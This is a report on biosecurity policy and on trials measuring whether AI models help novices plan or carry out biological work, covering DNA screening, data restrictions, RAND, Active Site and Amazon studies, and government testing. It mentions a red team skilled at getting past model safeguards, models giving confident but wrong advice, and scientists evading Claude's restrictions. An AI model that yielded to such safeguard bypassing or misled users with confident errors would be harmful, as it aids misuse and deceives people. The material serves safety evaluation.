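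People disagree about how far an American rule can reach abroad. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argued before the policy's release that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. It also described parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Adoption through trade is plausible for large suppliers that depend on the American market, and it would take far less diplomatic effort than a treaty, but it would have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

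### What screening keeps closed

Controlling synthesis orders instead of genome data left the genomes public, but it has created new closed information. A complete list of sequences of concern could be an information hazard, so NIST will have to decide how much of it each supplier and the public may see. NIST's test results are also sensitive, because publishing a supplier's failure would help other suppliers improve but would also show a would-be attacker which supplier to order from.

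*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) openly lists "strategic ambiguity" as a goal for 2030, meaning enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening projects. Their other goals are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 per cent identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that legitimate buyers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.

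Knowing how close suppliers come to those two percentages would be very useful to an assessor. NIST could publish an average for the whole industry without revealing how individual suppliers perform. If it publishes nothing, outsiders will have to guess how much protection screening provides. The same issue arises with reports of flagged orders, which will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Those authorities will then have the best evidence of how often anyone tries to buy something alarming. Publishing a yearly total, with orders that had innocent explanations counted separately, would reveal little to an attacker.

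Even supporters of screening don't regard it as a permanent solution. Monrad and colleagues accept that it may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then change their priorities. Gronvall calls it one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

### Restricting the data that train AI models

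AI has also reopened the question that the National Research Council answered in 2004. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, in work that Science published in August 2026. The viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. Such models learn from the public databases, so the people who choose the training data have some influence over what the models can do.

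Some developers have already left data out of training. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on genomes from across the living world, but voluntarily and publicly excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model is by design less useful to scientists who study those viruses for legitimate reasons.

In February 2026 a group that included Johns Hopkins researchers proposed a more general system in Science. Their "biosecurity data levels" would leave almost all biological data open and restrict a small part of it, with controls that tighten at each level. The restricted part would be mainly new data that connect a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. At the stricter levels, scientists would work with the data under supervision on secure computers.

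The proposal focuses on new data, which avoids the old objection that nobody can recall sequences that already exist in thousands of copies. A funder can still set conditions on an experiment that hasn't happened yet. The proposal also focuses on measurements of what genes do, which are much scarcer than sequences and probably more useful to a model.

The remaining open-science objections to restricting data are strong. Someone would have to judge which results to restrict, and health officials may need the same data to tell which natural strains to worry about. Scientists in poorer countries, who often collect the samples, could have to apply to foreign institutions for results from their own outbreaks. They might then share less, as the NSABB's majority feared over H5N1. Restricted data also get fewer independent checks, and a model trained on unchecked errors will repeat them.

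American legislators have so far focused more on protecting biological data from intruders. Two pairs of bills introduced in September 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency help protect biotechnology and genetic data systems, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bills would not limit what a developer may use to train a model.

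It seems worth trying a narrow version of data levels that covers a few kinds of new experiment and guarantees access to health agencies in many countries. The case for anything broader depends on whether withholding data reduces a model's danger more than its usefulness, and there is little public evidence on that yet.

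## Tests of AI help with biology done without classified knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Restricting biological data or access to AI models is worthwhile only if the models would otherwise help someone do harm. Since 2023, researchers have run trials to try to measure this help, which they call uplift. Usually some participants work with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while others have only the internet. The researchers used open sources and harmless or imaginary tasks, so they could publish much of their work, and outsiders can check it for mistakes.

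### Attack plans on paper

Worry about chatbots grew after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the chatbots produced sensitive information about pathogens within an hour. But the exercise had no comparison group, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes. It therefore could not show what the students would have found with a search engine.

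RAND then ran a trial with a comparison group, using models from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, assigned 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers in four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

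Four biologists and four security specialists rated how feasible the plans were on a scale from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, which gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. For example, a plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 instead of 5.

Plans from teams with a model scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

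Only four of the 12 teams worked without a model, so the result is imprecise. RAND's published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from the models of 2023, but weak evidence for or against a small one. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than the models did.

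One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary searching. The trial therefore tested the model together with its safeguards and couldn't show how useful the model would have been to someone who bypassed them.

RAND added three teams to one scenario. Two had practical operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of 15. The other team was skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of any.

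That score needs some caution because the team started late, only four experts graded its plan, and the plan was left out of the formal discussion after which experts revised their scores. Those revisions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team behind another that scored 5.11, but still well ahead of the other teams working on the same scenario.

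RAND's researchers read this team's chat logs and talked to its members. They concluded that the plan's biology scored well mainly because the team had read published research carefully, and that neither the model nor the team's skill with it had helped much. People without a background in biology wrote the best-rated plan by reading open papers. This is only one team, but its result counts somewhat against the view that AI is the main new danger. It was also only a plan, and the experts found many flaws in it.

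Mouton and colleagues stated that they used no classified information and did not require security clearances. They said so because some observers had suggested that researchers with clearances should take part in such exercises.

OpenAI published its own trial early in 2024, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants did written tasks with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild improvement in accuracy that was not statistically significant. Both trials are now out of date because developers have since replaced the models they tested several times.

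### An exam that the models began to win

By 2025, models had become much better at answering questions about biology. SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, developed the best-known measure, the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 difficult questions about laboratory problems, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 news report in the Hindustan Times.

About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions within their own expertise. Chan and colleagues report that the best model at the time got 43.8 per cent. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the newest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

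People using models scored much lower than models alone. The Hindustan Times reports that biology novices with AI help scored 28 per cent in a study that Scale AI's research division published in February 2026. That was still higher than the virologists' average. Newer models probably explain some of the gap between 28 and 61 per cent, but some may come from the users, who have to ask the right question and recognise a good answer.

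Models seem to help novices a lot with work done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison across eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

An exam like this also simplifies the work, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the facts needed to answer them. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, objected in 2025 that the written tests developers relied on could not show whether anyone could do the work by hand.

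The same objection applies to Anthropic's May 2025 trial, in which participants only wrote plans, so the trial could not measure how many of them could have followed one. Anthropic reported that participants using its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The effect was much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found a year or so earlier, and better models are a likely reason.

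Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards than it had used before. OpenAI and Google also tightened their precautions that year. All three companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This means they lacked evidence that the models were safe, not that they had found the models do provide such help.

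### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

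Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for stages in making a virus. Staff taught them safety and gave both groups a four-hour introduction to using AI, but offered no technical help. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals probably interfered less than they had in the RAND trial.

To limit bias, the team also registered its main measure publicly before the work began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as unsuccessful.

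The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6 per cent), so there is no sign on this measure that AI helped.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the team tracked. On one task, among people who attended regularly, 79.7 per cent succeeded with a model and 62.5 per cent without. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the team tested four tasks this way. If the tasks were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about one in ten.

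Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, so the estimate deserves less weight than a measure fixed in advance. However, several versions of the model gave similar estimates.

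*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account of the trial by Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, describes this as a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance. That is a fair reading, as long as anyone citing it mentions both the trend and its lack of significance.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the paper and authorised it. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), each had a representative on the board. AI companies have an interest in a reassuring result, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the team had publicly registered its plans.

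### How to read a wide interval

The interval around the figure of 1.4 is more informative than the figure alone. Suppose 20 in 100 novices can do a laboratory task using the internet. The central estimate, 1.42 before rounding, means about 28 would succeed with a model. At the bottom of the interval, 0.74, about 15 would, perhaps because the model gave them confident but wrong answers. At the top, 2.62, about 52 would.

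The evidence fits anything from a modest loss to a very large gain, though the statistical model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little on a typical task. The evidence is too weak to conclude either that AI gives novices no help or that it makes them 40 per cent more successful.

Anthropic's 2.53 also lies inside this interval. One trial measured written plans and the other measured laboratory work, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. Still, the lack of a significant effect in one trial does not necessarily conflict with the large effect in the other.

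The interval for the main measure is wider still. The ratio of 5.2 to 6.6 per cent is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the two intervals share an upper limit by coincidence). So few participants succeeded that if two more of those with a model had finished, the ratio would have risen to about 1.18, and AI users would have done slightly better.

The team had expected more successes. It planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

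The trial had a better chance, 73 per cent, of detecting a tripling of the odds. A larger trial could do better, but the cost rises quickly because each participant needs weeks of paid time in a working laboratory. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

Multiplying the estimate for one task along a chain of tasks can also overstate how much the models help. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give about 2.9, but the team's direct estimate for finishing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The models probably helped much more on some tasks than on others, and people can still fail at the task where the models help least.

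The interval covers uncertainty about the participants, tasks and models in the study, but not the effects of a better model, a more practised user or an extra six months. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People with AI may have had disappointing results because they lacked tacit knowledge or because the models gave bad advice. Which explanation is right matters for the future, because developers can improve a model's advice much more easily than a chatbot can teach someone manual skills.

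Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what written instructions can't. People who used the models more did no better on the task where the team could check this. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

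But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice would have trouble recognizing wrong answers that an expert might have discarded in seconds.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also reported that advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 models and the 2026 models.

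This makes the trial less reassuring than it first appeared. The result should last if participants were held back by lack of skill, but if the models' wrong answers held them back, it applies only to the models available that summer and may already be out of date. The transcripts don't show how much each factor contributed, because they can't show how the same people would have done with correct advice. Finding out would require repeating the trial with newer models.

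Such a repeat would have trouble keeping pace with model releases. The laboratory work finished in August 2025, the paper is dated February 2026, and the transcript analysis followed nearly nine months later. METR observes that in-depth trials often don't fit into companies' release schedules. A developer deciding whether to release a model will therefore usually have exam scores and results from quick planning tests for that model, but laboratory evidence only for an older one.

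### Amazon's test and the latest thresholds

Most large developers now set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. To apply one, they have to decide how much uplift is too much. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a detailed attempt to do this. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biological part had 139 participants in three groups.

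One group planned with only the internet, another used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and the third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design separates the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one. The researchers found that the two effects could differ, and in at least one field they went in opposite directions.

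Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. In biology the team found no material uplift over plans people wrote with a search engine, even though experts rated the instruction in 19 per cent of the AI-assisted plans as good as an expert's or better. This is a reason to be cautious about judging a model by how impressive it sounds.

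However, the rule for material uplift is strict, because an improvement must pass in both comparisons. This makes a false alarm less likely but a real effect easier to miss. In a safety test, a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, so there is a case for accepting more false alarms, even though the strict rule would be sensible in much of science.

Amazon was also testing its own product, and the paper does not name the model. The company says it changed the model's training and content filters to address the radiological result, then retested the model and found it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Outsiders can examine the method but can't repeat the test on the same model.

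In its September 2026 system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower biological threshold but not the higher one. This may be consistent with Amazon's result, because Amazon measured an average improvement in one trial, whereas a company may treat a threshold as reached because it can't show that the model falls below it. Comparisons between developers need to account for this difference.

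An outside assessor may learn from a developer's published report what the company decided, but not enough to judge whether the decision was right. Gupta and colleagues cite an assessment in which none of the developers' reports met all the criteria of STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

### Why the comparison is with public sources

An attacker could use a search engine anyway, so these trials compare a model with public tools to measure the extra help the model gives. In RAND's trial, teams got some troubling answers from the models, but these generally matched information already online. Without a comparison group, the same answers would have looked like evidence of a new danger.

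A public baseline has a practical advantage too. Any university or company can recreate it, and nobody needs a clearance to read the results.

An internet-only comparison group is becoming artificial, because an ordinary person searching the web in 2026 will see AI-written answers without asking for them. To keep AI away from their internet group, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display above their results. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI for help.

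Last year's models may be a more realistic comparison for a decision about a new model. But each generation could add only a little to the previous one while the total since 2022 became large, so developers would need to report both the change from last year's models and the total since 2022.

The public baseline describes a lone novice reasonably well, but a scientist at a state laboratory, or an insider with access to restricted material, starts with much more. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may give such people less relative help, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their case. They also think that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. None of the laboratory results above came from trained biologists.

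### What a harmless task can't show

The law forbids trials with real biological weapons, so every trial uses a substitute, either a plan that nobody carries out or a harmless laboratory exercise. These substitutes leave out much of what would make an attack difficult. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a choice of materials, and simplified some of the work. Participants did separate tasks without having to combine them into one project or hide what they were doing, and the trial did not cover delivery. Someone who succeeded at all five tasks would still have been far from having a weapon.

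Other features of the trial made the participants' work harder than an attacker's might be. They could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could take a year and practise every evening. It is therefore unclear whether, overall, an attacker would find success easier or harder than the participants did.

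Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk". In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she described existing studies as snapshots of where and how AI could help. Several studies together can cover more steps than one, but using them to estimate the end-to-end risk requires assumptions about the steps nobody has tested.

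### Graders who know only the open record

Nobody can try out the written plans, so experts have to judge them. Experts who have not seen government files must rely on open research and their own experience. Some of Amazon's 32 security graders may have had access to classified information earlier in their careers, since long service in the military, intelligence or law enforcement was one way to qualify as a grader. But they could not have cited a classified report to explain a low score.

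Knowing the results of old weapons trials could well change the grade a plan receives. A plan that looks sound to a university biologist may include a step that a state programme tried and abandoned, or rule out one that worked. Gupta and colleagues concede that their experts' estimates are projections, not based on direct evidence of what would happen.

This weakness distorts a comparison much less than an absolute estimate. If graders overrate every plan by two points because they don't know about some obstacle, the gap between the two groups stays the same. Blind grading also helps, because experts can't deliberately favor one group. The comparison is misleading mainly if AI-assisted plans contain more material that the graders can't judge. That is possible, particularly if models begin to work out things missing from the open literature.

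Absolute estimates of risk are hard to check against public evidence. Amazon's graders estimated the likelihood that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties, and their lowest average estimate was 2.6 per cent. The team compared such estimates with thresholds based on how often known attempts had succeeded, but few attempts are publicly known. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, and the typical biological attack killed nobody.

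The experts' figure of 2.6 per cent rests on so few cases that it could easily be several times too high or too low. It might still be useful for ranking plans, but it would be a mistake to multiply it by a number of potential attackers and treat the result as a forecast. Government files might narrow the range, though they did not prevent the errors in the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment.

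## How agencies and AI developers came to share biological testing, 2023 to 2026

AI developers mostly lack access to governments' classified research on biological weapons, and governments can test only publicly available models unless a company gives them access to a model before its release. In July 2023, several developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that covered biological risks and called for more red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find out what harm a system could do.

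Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office for countering weapons of mass destruction, said AI companies "all want to do a good job" but are "not quite sure exactly how to do that job," in an interview quoted in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. American and British officials have since set up several arrangements that combine the companies' models with government expertise. American officials have published a fair amount about who takes part but much less about what the tests found.

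### Which agency tests what

Callahan's office finished a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction in April 2024, and DHS released it that June. Specialists from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and independent testing groups contributed to it, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). FedScoop reports that DHS found that the companies' approaches varied and that their access to experts on chemical and biological threats was "inconsistent".

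Two of the recommendations concerned secrecy. DHS wanted federal agencies to agree on what to classify where AI and these weapons overlap, which suggests that one agency might have treated a test result as secret while another did not. It also wanted the government to train model testers about specific threats if they passed background checks or obtained clearances. That would have given testers knowledge that was not public, whereas in most later arrangements developers gave the government access to their models.

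In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing among agencies. DHS was to lead on chemical and biological threats, the Energy Department on nuclear and radiological ones, and the National Security Agency on cyber threats, according to Lawfare. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to test whether models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. It also had to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developers before a model's release. The institute had signed cooperation agreements with two American AI companies that August.

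Plans for biology were less advanced than those for nuclear weapons. The memorandum required the Energy Department to maintain classified and unclassified means of testing AI models for nuclear risks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. For chemical and biological threats, it called for a roadmap towards classified tests and a pilot project in which the department would provide the expertise and facilities to run them. Nuclear plans were probably further along because the long history of nuclear secrecy had already given the department cleared specialists and secure buildings for that work.

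The agencies had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write the roadmap, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). They had to set out the scope, scale and priority of the classified tests, and propose safeguards so that nobody would mistake a test for work on an offensive weapon. Critics had raised a similar worry in 2001 about the government's secret biodefence projects.

In November 2024 NIST announced an interagency group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose subjects include chemical and biological security. The Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISI still convenes the group.

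CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements "support testing in classified environments".

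That wording shows that the companies have agreed to classified testing, but not that CAISI has ever asked a model a secret biological question. The announcement does not mention biology or the 2024 roadmap. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the administration disclosed no details of the agreements. Outsiders can therefore tell that biology is part of the programme, but not how many of the 40 evaluations included it, who graded the answers or whether secret research affected the grades.

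Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has a similar role. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, ministers listed chemical and biological weapons among the risks it would study. They also promised a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Britain's biological defence research at Porton Down. This gives the institute a way to get secret British work, but the promise doesn't show how much of that work its testers have used.

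Microsoft has signed agreements with both the British and American institutes, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. A second government can catch the first one's mistakes. But American rules protect information that an ally supplies in confidence, so the public may not benefit from this check, though officials may.

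### The national laboratories

Some developers also work directly with government laboratories. In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons but also has a bioscience division. OpenAI said that experts and novices would carry out safe, standard laboratory tasks, as stand-ins for more worrying ones, with help from GPT-4o, a model that could take spoken questions and look at images. Los Alamos described the same study as a test of experts.

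OpenAI's announcement does not mention classified work, but a scientist who has read classified files could still use that knowledge to improve an unclassified study. The scientist could choose a harmless task that resembles a real obstacle without telling anyone why, so outsiders could not tell that the study was better.

Government scientists also test models themselves. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories have tried the company's models on problems in their fields. OpenAI has also installed models on a Los Alamos supercomputer shared by the nuclear security laboratories. When a model runs on secure government machines, cleared scientists can in principle ask it questions that they could not send to a company.

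### What a cleared expert can add

Someone with access to secret files can help at three points in a test.

Testers begin by choosing a scenario, meaning who the imagined attacker is and what they want. Researchers without clearances have to invent one from public cases, as RAND did for the four in its early trial. An intelligence analyst may know what real groups have looked for and where they gave up. The analyst could tell the testers which of four scenarios is closest to a real concern, and this would reveal fairly little. But the advice would be wrong if the intelligence were wrong, as it was in 2002, when American analysts were sure about an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

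Closed knowledge probably matters most in the next step, when experts grade the model's answers. Steph Guerra, who now leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, once served on a small federal team that tested models with questions about biological attacks. She told RAND that the models gave "really creative, useful information" with a lot of confidence. An expert who knows only the open literature may be unable to tell when a confident answer is wrong on a subject that governments have kept closed.

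An average can look about right even when many of the judgements behind it are wrong. Suppose experts without clearances review ten AI-assisted plans and judge four of them workable. A grader with a clearance knows that two of those four depend on something a state programme tried and abandoned, and that one of the six rejected plans would have worked. The number of workable plans falls only from four to three, but three of the ten verdicts have changed.

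A cleared grader can also recognise an answer that matches a secret. If a model worked out from public sources something that a government had kept secret for decades, graders without clearance might mark the answer as unsupported or odd, because only someone who had seen the file would know it was correct.

Testers also have to decide which of a model's errors matter. Two models that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly get the same ordinary score, even if one is wrong about trivia and the other about something every plan needs to succeed. Someone who knows why past programmes failed can give more weight to the errors that would stop an attacker, though published histories of those programmes also help somewhat.

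### The costs of using secret knowledge

A tester who works with classified files needs training in the right branch of biology, a security clearance, a need to know that covers the particular file, and enough practice with AI models to get good answers from them. Few people are likely to have all four, especially at universities that refuse secret work. A developer about to release a model may not be able to wait until one is available.

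Officials may also be unable to tell a developer why they judged its model too helpful on some subject, so its engineers have to guess what to fix. They may block too little, or block so much that ordinary scientists lose a useful tool. Officials can reduce the problem by giving security clearances to a few of the company's staff, or by asking for a particular change without explaining it. DHS did something similar when its biodefence laboratory, NBACC, found a weakness and another department quietly revised a technical standard.

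This matters less while testing is voluntary, because a company can ignore advice it finds unconvincing. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published in Axios, reported increasing calls for government review to replace voluntary consultation, with CAISI as a possible focal point. If officials could stop a release, a company would need a way to challenge a finding based on evidence it could not read.

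Outsiders are in a worse position than the developer. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public "needs to know" that the government is reviewing the most powerful models. Officials could confirm this without publishing any results, but the public would then have to trust reviews that no outsider could check.

Parts of the test itself can also be classified. A cleared grader who explains why a plan would fail may be repeating classified information, which would make the comment classified too. Officials can't put classified questions to a model on a company's ordinary computers, so every new version has to be tested in a secure facility. Academics can't check those questions for flaws. Recording only a numerical score avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out the explanation that would help the developer most.

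One advantage of keeping test questions closed is that they are less likely to end up in the next model's training data, which would make a high score much less meaningful. But a company or university can get this advantage by keeping its questions private, without classifying anything.

### A test with a published design

Other researchers have published their attempts to improve biological testing. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run of a new benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Most of the team worked for Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that later helped Amazon with its trial. The paper is the last of three, and the first two explain how the team broke an attacker's work into tasks and wrote questions about them.

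The team criticised earlier benchmarks for mostly testing whether a model's answer was correct, not whether it added anything to what a search engine would find. The team also objected that the benchmarks rarely distinguished between more and less capable attackers, and that they concentrated on biology even though some of an attacker's problems aren't biological. Many also replaced the organisms of most concern with safer ones, which can mislead because a model may have learned more about one than about the other.

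The new benchmark has 1,010 questions that call for long written answers. It has no answer key, so it reveals less than a question set that includes correct answers. Without a key, people have to mark the answers because a computer can't.

Fifteen experts did the marking. Some had doctorates in microbiology or related sciences, while others specialised in biological defence or in the covert operations of terrorists and states. They received 942 answers after the team removed refusals and nonsense, and each expert rated between about 200 and 400 of them. That works out at roughly three to six experts per answer. They used five scales:

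- accuracy, from 0 to 10;
- completeness, from 0 to 10;
- novelty compared with existing knowledge, from 0 to 5;
- the chance that an ordinary user would accept the answer and stop looking, from 0 to 100;
- the danger to the public if the answer were freely available, from 0 to 10.

Evaluators can use these scales without a security clearance. The fourth helps identify which errors matter. A wrong answer that a user accepts could waste months of an attacker's time, while one that the user doubts leads only to another search. Separating accuracy from completeness also helps, because an answer can be entirely correct and still leave out the hard part.

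Ackerman and colleagues concluded that their benchmark was a viable and nuanced way to assess a model quickly. The trial run shows that the benchmark is practical, despite faults in one of the two marking tools. But the trial covered only one model, and nobody can check the experts' ratings against what would really happen. The experts could know a lot about terrorism and still share gaps in their knowledge of old weapons trials.

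Even this team withheld the model's name, because the model refused so few questions that publicising its performance might have helped someone choose it. Other researchers can study and criticise the method, but they can't repeat the test on the same model and compare results.

### What only the developers know

Private companies have built up their own closed evidence. It includes the full results of their red-teaming, which published safety reports usually give only in part, and usage data, the record of what customers ask a model and what it answers. Unlike a trial, which shows what an imaginary attacker might achieve, usage data can show what real people are trying to do.

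Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made a little of this public on 10 September. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of this was cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and similar misuse, but the report also describes five biological cases. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

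In each case, scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service got around its restrictions and used its model, Claude, for research that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. The company did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What it withheld | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was involved | Working scientists, several with links to state or military research | Names, institutions and countries | No |
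| What Claude did | The general kind of help, from editing to drafting a whole grant application | The conversations and some technical detail | No |
| How much it helped | An estimate in one case that the help was limited and mostly clerical | The evidence behind the estimate | No |
| What happened next | Account bans, and warnings to authorities and affected AI companies | Which authorities, and what they did | Only if a recipient confirms it |
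| How common such work is | About 35 research efforts linked to "adversarial state institutions" in 30 days, mostly ordinary civilian science | How it searched and how many accounts it covered | No |

Outsiders could confirm almost nothing about the biological cases beyond the fact that Anthropic had made these claims. The rest of the same publication is easier to check because it includes details that the biological cases lack. Some of its sections on cybercrime and fraud give web domains and network addresses that other companies can look for in their own records, and the section on copying AI models names Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

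Anthropic had a decent reason for not naming the scientists or their laboratories. It said that naming them could expose them to harm, and it would be unfair to link people publicly to biological weapons because of conversations that may have been innocent. But an unnamed institution can't reply, and journalists can't contact it with questions.

The lack of detail also left readers dependent on Anthropic's careful wording, which headlines tend to leave out. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) referred to "possible biological weapons development" in its full headline. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* went a little further, although its article noted that the company had not disclosed the researchers' names. Anthropic wrote that the cases showed "state actors of concern" doing significant dual-use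 research and routinely evading its controls, but were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

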